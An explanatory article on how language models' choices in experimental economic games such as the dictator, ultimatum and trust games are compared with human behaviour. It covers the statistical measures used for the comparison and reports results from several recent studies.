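# How AI behaviour differs from human behaviour in experiments, and how the differences are measured

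## What is compared when an AI takes an experiment made for people?

Economists and psychologists have spent decades devising games, choice problems and dilemmas that show how people share, bargain, cooperate and judge. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these experiments to language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on text to predict what comes next. The model receives the instructions in writing, and the researcher treats its answer as its choice and compares it with what human participants did. A typical finding is "the model gives more than people do" or "the model cooperates less". Such findings depend on how the researcher ran the model, on which people supplied the human data, and often on a theoretical prediction used as a second point of comparison.

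### Where the practice comes from

Three papers that first circulated in 2022 or 2023 set the pattern. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) worked with American political surveys. For each real respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory from the recorded age, sex, race, income and political leaning, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continue it with an answer. They called the result a "silicon sample". In one test, human judges read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans and guessed whether a person or GPT-3 had written each list. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human. By 2025 the paper had more than 1,300 citations, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

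In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) re-ran four classic experiments on OpenAI models, including a bargaining game and Stanley Milgram's obedience study. These experiments measure what people do, rather than what they say in surveys. The paper's "Turing Experiment" tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a whole group of participants, whereas Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine can pass for one person.

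Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed the economists' version in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Economic theorists have long used *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational agent. They assign it resources and preferences, then deduce what it would do. Horton, Filippas and Manning argued that a researcher can describe the same resources and preferences to a language model in plain words and observe what it does. They called such a model *Homo silicus*. Their first draft used GPT-3; the revision of February 2026 covers dozens of later models.

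### How a researcher runs a model as a subject

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce an answer, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

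The researcher has to turn the experiment into a prompt, a piece of text whose natural continuation is a decision. In the bargaining prompt of Aher and colleagues, a Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers $4 of it to a Ms. Huang, and the text stops just before she accepts or rejects. The researcher can let the model write the next word, or can read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly. Suppose "accept" has a probability of 0.57 and "reject" 0.38. Together they make 0.95, which Aher and colleagues call the validity rate, and the simulated acceptance rate is 0.57 divided by 0.95, or 60%. They advise rewording the prompt until the validity rate is close to one before looking at the choices, because a researcher who saw the choices first could adjust the wording until the hoped-for result appeared.

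Other researchers ask the model for an answer in a fixed format and repeat the request many times. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small and medium-sized open models this way on several games, with 30 runs per model for the repeated games and six batches of 50 for the one-shot games.

How much the runs differ depends on a setting called temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely answer even more likely. The 60% acceptance rate in the example above would rise to 64% at temperature 0.7 and 79% at 0.3, with the same model and question. Horton and colleagues and Aher and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most of their work, while Bin Tareaf used 0.7. A percentage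 from repeated runs therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings, unlike a percentage from a human sample.

A hundred runs of a model are like a hundred rolls of one die, not a sample of a hundred people. More rolls give a better estimate of how that die is loaded, but no information about other dice. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 an old question about fairness, in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They varied the size of the increase and the persona the model was told to adopt, which ranged from socialist to libertarian. In about half of the combinations, all 100 runs returned the same answer.

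In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) suggests that a model might stand for one typical person, might stand for a whole population, so that each run draws a new person, or might contain many identities that a suitable prompt calls up. The population reading fits the evidence badly, since repeated answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied far less than the answers of human players. Researchers who want a varied sample have therefore varied the prompt. Argyle and colleagues used backstories, and Aher and colleagues used 1,000 combinations of title and surname. The names had a stable effect in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022: pairs of names with a high acceptance rate at one low offer also had a high rate at other low offers. This consistency does not show that real people with those names differ in the same way.

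A model has no memory of earlier calls unless the researcher writes the earlier exchange into the prompt. Horton and colleagues could therefore show the same simulated person four versions of one question without any risk that earlier versions would influence later answers, which no experimenter can do with people. The lack of memory also makes games of several rounds harder to design, because the researcher has to decide how much of the history to include and in what form.

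Results also depend on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it is well suited to prompts that stop mid-sentence. The assistants in public use are aligned models, which are base models trained further, on examples and on human or automated ratings, to give answers that people approve of. A reasoning model has also learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, recommends testing base and aligned versions side by side, because the extra training can introduce biases. Results from one model are a poor guide to how another will behave, even when the two are of similar type. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, the rate of cooperation in the same game ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model.

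### The five games and how people play them

Much of the evidence comes from five games. For each one, game theory predicts what players would do if they sought only their own payoff and expected the others to do the same.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another player, who has to accept the split. A dictator with $10 might give $3 and keep $7, but a selfish one would give nothing.

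The ultimatum game adds a veto. The proposer suggests a split, and if the responder refuses it, both get nothing. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10, the proposer keeps $6. Since any amount is better than nothing, a selfish responder accepts every positive offer, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible.

In the trust game, two players start with $10 each. The first may send any part of that money to the second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second returns as much as she likes. If the first player sends everything, the second holds $40. A selfish receiver would keep it all, so a selfish sender would send nothing. Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that in the original 1995 experiment, 30 of 32 senders sent some money, $5.16 on average.

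In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so the prediction is that both defect, although both would be better off cooperating. The prediction is the same for a repeated game if the players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in the final round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

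A public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players start with 20 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives 0.4 points to each player, so contributing a point gives the group 1.6 points in total but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 points, but a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. Players who care only about their own points are therefore predicted to contribute nothing.

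People do not play like this, and for most of the games researchers have measured the difference using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. The dictator average comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, which is summarised in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023). *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covered 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. Bin Tareaf took the trust, prisoner's dilemma and public goods figures below from the literature as human benchmarks, the human data with which a model's answers are compared.

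| Decision | Game-theoretic prediction | Usual human result |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | 0% | 28% on average; 64% of dictators give something |
| Ultimatum: share offered | Smallest possible amount | 40% on average |
| Ultimatum: response | Accept any positive offer | 16% of offers rejected |
| Trust: share sent | 0% | 50% |
| Trust: share of the available amount returned | 0% | 37% |
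| Repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | 0% | Study averages between 20% and 50%, falling over the rounds |
| Public goods: share contributed | 0% | About 50% in round 1, about 15% in round 10 |

These averages vary with the population and the protocol. Henrich (2000) compared ultimatum games among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon with a control experiment in Los Angeles, and concluded that culture may heavily influence economic decisions. A model that misses the average of one human population may therefore still be close to that of another. As for the protocol, Cochard and Flage found that dictators leave somewhat more to the other player when the two have a loss to share instead of a gain, and Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer a smaller share when the sum being divided is larger. The effect of the sum complicates any comparison with a language model, for which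 $10 and $10,000 are both just words in a prompt. Lin asks researchers at least to give people and models similar tasks and instructions.

### Why a direction needs a reference point

A model that splits $10 evenly in the dictator game gives 22 percentage points more than the human average and 50 points more than the selfish prediction of zero. One researcher could truthfully report that the model is more generous than people, and another that it is less rational, based on the same gift. If the model gave $1, they could report that it is less generous and more rational. The direction of difference, the sign of the gap between AI and human behaviour, can be interpreted only once the scale and the reference point are fixed.

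The word "rational" causes particular trouble here. Economists have a standard way to describe a player who dislikes being better off than others, which Cochard and Flage use in their analysis. Such a player values an outcome at her own payoff minus β times her lead over the other player, where β measures how much the lead bothers her. If she gives away *g* dollars out of 10, up to an even split, the value to her is

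(10 − *g*) − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*.

Each dollar she gives lowers this value when β is below one half, so she gives nothing, and raises it when β is above one half, so she gives $5. With β at 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4 to her and sharing equally is worth 5, so the even split is a consistent choice for someone who wants something other than money alone. In this literature, "less rational" usually means only "further from the selfish prediction".

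A high offer in the ultimatum game is not necessarily kind. In the same theory, responders have an aversion to being behind, α, and refuse anything below α/(1 + 2α) of the pie. If α is 1, that threshold is one third, so a proposer who cares only about money but expects to meet such a responder will offer at least $3.34 out of $10. A language model's offer of $4 may therefore match what either a generous or a cautious player would do, and the offer alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The dictator game is the better test of generosity because the recipient cannot veto the offer.

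In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more often than game theory predicts but far less than always, so a model can differ from them in either direction. Reporting only that a model "differs from humans" doesn't distinguish one that always cooperates, which is as far from the game theory prediction as possible, from one that never cooperates, which matches it exactly. Comparing averages can also hide differences. In the dictator game, more than a third of people give nothing, so a model that gave 28% every time would match the human mean but behave like few actual people.

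### Stand-ins for people, or agents in their own right

Whether a gap between AI and human behaviour is a problem depends on why researchers measured it. Horton and colleagues state that they want to understand humans, and that studying the models' own behaviour is a separate but also valuable line of research. They treat a simulated experiment as a cheap pilot, which researchers can use to try out wordings and develop hypotheses before recruiting participants. The results still need confirmation with real people. Both of the uses that Lin describes, playing human roles and modelling human thought, also serve the purpose of understanding humans. For that purpose every gap is an error, and newer models still show gaps. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that survey samples simulated with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still diverge meaningfully from the human reference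 samples.

The other purpose is to learn how AI agents behave, since they increasingly act in settings where people used to deal only with one another. Human data then provide a familiar scale, and matching them need not be the goal. Aher and colleagues call any systematic gap between simulation and human data a "distortion", and add that some distortions are desirable. Their clearest example comes from general-knowledge questions, such as the melting temperature of aluminium. With text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of 2022, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. Such accuracy makes the model a poor simulation of a human crowd, but it is useful in a science tutor.

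In their ultimatum game with text-davinci-002, simulated men accepted $2 out of $10 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only 20% of the time. Human experiments have repeatedly found differences by sex, though not always the same ones, so a simulation without any such difference might be less accurate. But the same behaviour would be a flaw in an agent handling real offers, because its decisions would depend on the title in front of a surname.

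The even split is harder to judge because whether it is a mistake depends on the use. It is plainly an error when an economist is piloting a dictator experiment, since it would lead her to expect far too much giving. It is probably the right answer when two flatmates ask an assistant to divide an unexpected refund. A purchasing agent that gives half of every gain to the seller, however, would cost its client a lot of money.

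## How is the difference between AI and human behaviour measured?

A claim that a model is "human-like" means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used. In an invented example, players can give another person 0, 25 or 50 points. Among the human players, 30% give nothing, 20% give 25 and 50% give 50, while a language model gives 50 every time. On one common measure, the model scores as more human-like than people do. On another, it scores as less human-like than a program that picks one of the three amounts at random. Both results are correct because the measures summarise different features of the same answers.

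### Gaps between averages

The simplest measure is the signed difference in means:

*d* = mean of the model's answers − mean of the human answers.

The human mean is 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 and the model's mean is 50, so the gap is +20. The plus sign means the model gives more on average.

A gap of 20 points on this scale is not directly comparable with a gap of half a point on a seven-point questionnaire. Researchers therefore divide each gap by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their mean. Here that is 21.8 points, so the standardised gap is +0.92. The model's own standard deviation would be a poor divisor because it is zero in this example and often small in real data, which would make almost any gap look enormous.

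In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 12 tasks built from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. Over the nine tasks that allow a comparison of distributions, the average standardised gap between model and human answers was 0.26 for Claude Opus 5, 0.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for GPT 5.6 Sol, all 2026 models. The researchers dropped the signs before averaging so that answers that were too high in one task would not cancel out answers that were too low in another. The averages therefore show how far each model is from people, but not in which direction.

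A model can match the human average even if its answers vary more or less than people's, so Huang and colleagues also divide the model's standard deviation by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The three models, in the same order as above, scored 0.53, 0.70 and 0.63. Two sets of answers can have the same mean and standard deviation but be distributed differently, so researchers also compare how often models and people choose each option.

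### Typical answers and whole distributions

Mei and colleagues introduced the behavioural Turing test in 2024 to score how typical a model's answers are. It works by drawing one answer at random from the model and one from the human data. The model wins if its answer is the more common of the two among humans. Write *p*ₖ for the share of people who choose option *k*, and *q*ₖ for the share of the model's answers on that option. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, calculate the exact chance of winning as

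*W* = Σₖ Σₗ *q*ₖ *p*ₗ · 1[*p*ₖ > *p*ₗ],

where the last term is 1 if option *k* is more common among humans than option *l*, and 0 otherwise.

The model in the example always plays 50, the most common human answer. It wins whenever the human draw is 0 or 25, so its score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.50. The natural comparison is with the score people get against each other, which is 0.31. A person wins with 50 against 0 or 25 (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) and with 0 against 25 (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). People score below one half against each other because a tie counts as a win for neither side.

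The model scores higher than people because it never gives the less common answers that half of them give. No other way of answering could score higher. A score above the human one is therefore a sign that the model's answers are too concentrated, and doesn't prove that it imitates people very well.

The score also depends only on how common each answer is, so when everyone gives 50, a gift of 49 scores as badly as a gift of nothing. Small changes in the data can also change the score sharply. If 34% of people choose the first of three options and 33% choose each of the others, a model that always chooses the first scores 0.66. If one person in a hundred switches from the first option to the second, the same model scores zero. When Saxena and colleagues resampled the data from their spending survey, Turing scores varied far more than a distribution measure did.

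The Wasserstein distance uses the whole distribution. It is the average distance that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Take 100 people from the example. To match the model, the 30 who gave nothing would have to move up by 50 points and the 20 who gave 25 would have to move up by 25, while the other 50 stay put. The average move is (30 × 50 + 20 × 25) / 100 = 20 points, or 0.40 of the 50-point range. In general, if *F* is the share of answers at or below *x*, the distance is the area between the two curves:

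*W*₁ = ∫ |*F*(model) − *F*(human)| d*x*.

A program that picks among the three amounts at random, with equal probability, answers 0 a third of the time, compared with 30% for people, and 25 or less two thirds of the time, compared with 50%. Its curve differs from the human one by 0.033 over the first 25 points of the scale and by 0.167 over the next 25, so the area between them is 5 points, or 0.10 of the range. By this measure the random program is four times closer to people than the model is, even though its answers don't depend on the game. It does well because human answers are spread out. Saxena and colleagues therefore report a random responder as a baseline in their economic games, and it proved hard to beat.

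Two samples of people never match exactly, so a distance of zero is also the wrong target in practice. Huang and colleagues estimated the unavoidable distance by resampling their human data. In single-round games it was 2.0, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 21.3 from the human distribution and Claude Opus 5 was 26.7. Sampling noise in the human data cannot explain distances that large.

The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model gives more or less than people do. The model that always gives 50 is 0.40 of the range away from people. If players could give any amount, a model that always gave 30, the human mean, would be equally far away (0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points). But the gap in the mean is +20 for the model that always gives 50 and zero for the one that always gives 30. Their Turing scores are 0.50 and zero respectively, the latter because no person gives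 30.

The distance also requires options with a natural order. A household that receives unexpected income might save it, spend it or repay a debt, and there is no obvious distance between these choices. For such questions researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ),

which measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the human answers. It is zero for a perfect match. If people sometimes choose an option that the model never chooses, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by smoothing: they mix every distribution with 1% of a uniform one, in which all options are equally likely.

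With that correction, the model that always gives 50 has a divergence of 2.65 bits, compared with 0.10 for the random program. With 0.1% smoothing instead of 1%, the model's divergence rises to 4.29 bits, although its behaviour is the same. The result therefore depends partly on how much smoothing the researcher chooses, and also on the order of *p* and *q* in the formula. Swapping them gives the model a divergence of exactly 1 bit, with no smoothing needed. An answer can also be missing by chance. If a model chooses an option 2% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the option won't appear in 50 runs.

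The table compares the three ways of answering with the human distribution. The last column shows a simulation that reproduces the human shares exactly.

| Measure | Always gives 50 | Picks at random | Exact copy of the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | +20 | −5 | 0 |
| Standardised difference | +0.92 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Behavioural Turing score | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
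| Wasserstein distance (share of range) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, 1% smoothing | 2.65 bits | 0.10 bits | 0 |

Only the Turing score ranks the constant answer above the exact copy. The measures also conflict in real data. Saxena and colleagues found that several 2026 language models outscored people on the Turing test in economic games but covered too little of the human distribution.

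### When a gap is small enough to ignore

A researcher who finds a gap usually tests whether it is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance variation would easily produce. A non-significant result is not evidence that the model and people behave alike, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often make this mistake.

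An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the model and humans behave similarly. The researcher first chooses a margin ε, the largest gap that would still be negligible, and then tests whether the true gap lies between −ε and +ε. Usually, the model passes if the entire 90% confidence interval of the gap falls inside that range. Before the first run of the experiments on twelve open models, Bin Tareaf set margins of 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 7 for the trust game and 10 for public goods contributions. Setting the margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing one just wide enough to contain the gap they observed.

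Tests for a difference and tests for equivalence can give any combination of results, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out. For example, if the gap is 3 points, the equivalence margin is 5 and the standard error is 1, the 90% interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6, so the gap is both statistically significant and negligible. If the standard error is 3 points instead, the interval runs from about −1.9 to 7.9, and the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

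A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. In Bin Tareaf's study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, put 40% of its points into the common pool in the first round, with almost no variation over 30 runs. The human benchmark is 50%, so the model passed the equivalence test at the very edge of the margin. A significance test on the same runs would have shown a clear difference. Whether 10 percentage points is negligible is a judgement that depends on how the model will be used, and it can't be settled by a statistical test. The procedure also treats the human benchmark as a fixed number, although it is an estimate from experiments whose results vary.

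Both tests become misleading if the researcher counts each run as a separate person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that this inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning around independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the total number of answers. Suppose a model's average gift has a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings. An experiment with 20 wordings has a standard error of about 2.2 points (10 / √20), whether the researcher runs each wording 50 or 5,000 times. An experiment with a single wording can have a tiny standard error, but that error describes only the average for that wording.

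Statistically significant results are easy to obtain from models because runs are cheap and responses vary little. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers validate simulated participants, and found that many count how often a model reproduces the direction and significance of a published effect. In the largest such comparison, Cui and colleagues had models repeat 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, which makes the 81% much weaker evidence that models respond as people do.

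### Sorting answers into rational, human-like and other

Some experiments ask questions that most people answer differently from how economic theory says they should. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) classifies a model's answers to such questions as rational, human-like or other.

Two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 illustrate the method. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. In both questions, the gamble leaves the person with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the certain option leaves $1,500. Someone who cares only about the final amount should therefore choose the same way both times. Most people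 choose the certain option in the first question and the gamble in the second.

Bini and colleagues call the answer rational if the model takes the certain option in both questions, human-like if it follows the majority of people, and "other" otherwise. They ask each model each question 100 times and test whether a category accounts for more than half of the answers. With independent runs, 63 answers in one category are enough for 99% confidence.

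This method suits questions for which a difference in means would be meaningless, but its categories are coarse. A model that gambles on both the gain and the loss is also consistent, and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows for people who like risk. The method still classes its answer as "other", together with the inconsistent pattern of gambling on the gain and accepting the certain loss.

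As with the Turing score, "human-like" has a narrow meaning here. If 60% of people give the majority answer, a model that gives it every time is labelled human-like, although 40% of people answer differently. If 60% choose the certain gain on one question and 60% gamble on the loss on another, as few as 20% may do both. The share of people who give each answer is therefore as important as the label. These questions became famous because people depart from the theory on them, so a high rate of "rational" answers does not show how a model compares with people on problems that people solve well.

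### Comparing effects instead of levels

Many experiments measure the effect of a treatment, such as a persuasive message. Researchers might show the message to half of the participants and compare their support for a policy with that of the other half. The treatment effect is the mean support with the message minus the mean support without it. To judge how well a model simulates people, researchers calculate the same difference from the model's answers, repeat this for many experiments, and correlate the predicted effects with the actual ones.

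The effects found in simulated participants can correlate perfectly with those found in people even when the simulation gets average responses and effect sizes badly wrong. Suppose a message raises average support from 50 to 52 among people and from 70 to 76 among simulated participants. The simulation gets the direction right but overstates support by at least 20 points in both conditions. If two other messages raise human support by 4 and 6 points and simulated support by 12 and 18, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 1. Subtracting one condition's mean from the other's removes any error that is the same in both. The correlation is also unaffected by a constant positive multiplier, because it measures only how closely the two sets of effects follow a rising straight line. A campaign could use this simulation to identify the most effective message, but the predicted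 benefit would be three times the real one.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to simulate participants' answers in 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Predicted and actual effects correlated strongly, including for studies that appeared after the model's training data ended, but the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

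In newer and smaller models, the size of an effect can vary widely even when the correlations with human results are similar. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some of these people also saw an AI-generated credibility label. The researchers calculated how far the labels shifted ratings for 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The correlation between human and model shifts was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Google's Gemma 2 and 0.72 for Meta's Llama 3.2.

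They also compared partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the label explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. It was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.001 for Gemma, but 0.168 for Llama, more than fifty times the human value. A correlation of 0.72 does not reveal this difference.

Partial eta squared and other standardised effect sizes can mislead because they depend on how much the answers vary. If a message raises support by 2 points and human answers have a standard deviation of 20, the standardised effect is 0.1. If a model's answers shift by the same 2 points but have a standard deviation of 5, the effect is 0.4, because the simulated participants disagreed less with each other. Readers also need the raw effects to tell whether a larger standardised effect comes from a bigger shift or from less varied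 answers.

A simulation can also make the opposite error and get the levels roughly right but the effects wrong. If people score 50 in one condition and 52 in the other, a model that scores 51 in both is only one point off in each condition but misses the whole effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether accuracy on levels predicts accuracy on effects, using an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions on climate attitudes and behaviour. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three lightweight models from 2024 and 2025, simulated every participant.

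Li and Ji measured how accurately AI models predicted the level of people's answers using the mean absolute error, the average distance between each person's real answer and the simulated one. The AI models' errors were 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 points of two simple regression models trained on human data. The AI models' estimates of treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the error of the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

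Choosing a prompt for its accuracy on levels could make the estimated effects of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji selected the prompt with the lowest mean absolute error for people who received no intervention, so the selection didn't test whether the model would respond correctly to one. The selected prompt, which included the answers of six similar real participants, made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of a real pro-environmental task, the error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The study covered only small models and one subject area, and larger models may do better, but it shows that accurate levels don't guarantee accurate effects.

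The mean absolute error also favours models that give the same answer for everyone. In the example with 0, 25 and 50 points, the model that always gives 50 is wrong by 20 points per person on average, while a simulation that matches the human shares exactly but assigns the answers to individuals at random is wrong by 23.

### What makes a direction systematic

If one model gives more than people in one game, that is a result about that model. The general claim that AI gives more than people needs evidence that the direction of the difference stays the same when incidental features of the experiment change, namely the game, the model, the wording and the human sample.

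Bin Tareaf's results on the ultimatum game show how much the conclusion can depend on which model is tested. The human benchmark is an offer of 40%. Google's Gemma2-9B offered 22% on average, and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, offered 51%. Both models' offers hardly varied from run to run, so both gaps are many times larger than their standard errors. A researcher who tested only Gemma would have reported that AI offers less than people, and one who tested only Mistral would have reported that it offers more, both with overwhelming statistical significance. More runs of the same model would have increased either researcher's certainty without making the conclusion about AI more accurate.

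Of the twelve models, eight offered more than 40%, three offered less and one matched it. Leaving out the one that matched, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time if each model were equally likely to offer more or less. The average over all twelve models is 42.5%, with a standard error of about 4 points if each model counts as one observation. Most of the models differ sharply from people individually, but as a group they show no clear tendency to offer more or less.

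Even this calculation is too generous, because the models are not independent. Seven of the twelve belong to Alibaba's Qwen series and may share training data and methods. Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence than agreement between several sizes of the same model. But models from the same developer can also produce very different results. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models to forecast the effects in a large behavioural experiment. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

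For changes in wording and presentation, Bin Tareaf uses a sign-stability score: the share of conditions in which an effect has the same sign as in human experiments. The idea carries over to gaps between AI and people. If *d*ᶜ is the gap in condition *c*, and there are *n* conditions, then

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᶜ 1[*d*ᶜ has the claimed sign].

Suppose a model gives 22 points more than people do with the original instructions, and the gap is +15, +10, +8 and −3 with four other wordings. The gap is positive in four of five conditions, so *S* is 0.8. A score near 0.5 would mean that the direction of the gap depends on the wording the researcher chose. In Bin Tareaf's scheme, a finding counts as robust only if it scores at least 0.8 in three or more model families and does not reverse when the payoffs change.

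The score ignores the size of the gaps, so a gap of +0.1 counts as much as a gap of +40. It is therefore best to report the range of the gaps as well, which is 25 points in this example (from −3 to +22). The sign is stable by the 0.8 rule, but the gaps are too spread out to predict how much more the model will give under a sixth wording. Setting a minimum size also keeps tiny fluctuations from counting. Bin Tareaf, for example, counts behaviour as moving in the human direction over the rounds of a game only if the change exceeds 0.10 on the outcome's own scale.

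Consistency across games is harder to establish, because researchers first have to decide which games measure the same thing. If a model gave more than humans in the dictator game and returned more in the trust game, both results would support a claim that it is more generous. If it gave more but returned less, researchers could not call it more or less generous overall, even if both differences were statistically significant. High offers in the ultimatum game would add little evidence of generosity, since fear of rejection can also produce them.

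The choice of human sample can also change whether a model appears to be above or below the human average. An offer of 35% is below the pooled human average of 40%, but it would be above the average in a population that typically offers 30%. Most of the experiments behind Bin Tareaf's benchmarks recruited university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. If a gap reverses when the human data come from somewhere else, the model differs from one population rather than from people in general.

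## Do AI models share more than people do?

Whether AI models act more or less generously than people depends mainly on the role they play. As dictators, most give more than the human average, though a few recent ones give nothing. Their offers in the ultimatum game are sometimes above the human average and sometimes below it. As responders, most accept offers that many people would refuse.

### The first large comparison

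*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly college or high-school students, who had played the same games on an online classroom platform. The models played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

GPT-4 gave exactly half in every dictator game and every ultimatum game, while people give about 28% in the first and offer about 40% in the second. On average, both models gave more than people in both games and returned more in the trust game. Many people give nothing as dictators or return nothing in the trust game, but neither model ever did. The models became more generous when the researchers asked them to explain their choices or told them that a third party would be watching.

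Some models from developers other than OpenAI also split the money evenly. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the games on the flagship models of five developers in July 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. Most of them gave $50 out of $100 as dictators. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with the same human data. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 runs. DeepSeek-V3 and the small Qwen2.5-7B also gave more than people, but Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, did not.

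### Dictators and their advisers

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Federal Reserve, found larger differences between models. It tested ten models that anyone can download. In its dictator game, the other player can refuse the money, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot and so loses nothing. Some prompts addressed the model directly as a player. Others described a game between Player A and Player B and asked the model either to play as A or to advise A.

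The table shows the average share given in each role, calculated from the study's regression estimates. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

| Model | Addressed as a player | Playing as A | Advising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 46% | 45% | 1% |
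| Phi 4 Reasoning (Microsoft) | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (Microsoft) | 34% | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 51% | 54% | 53% |

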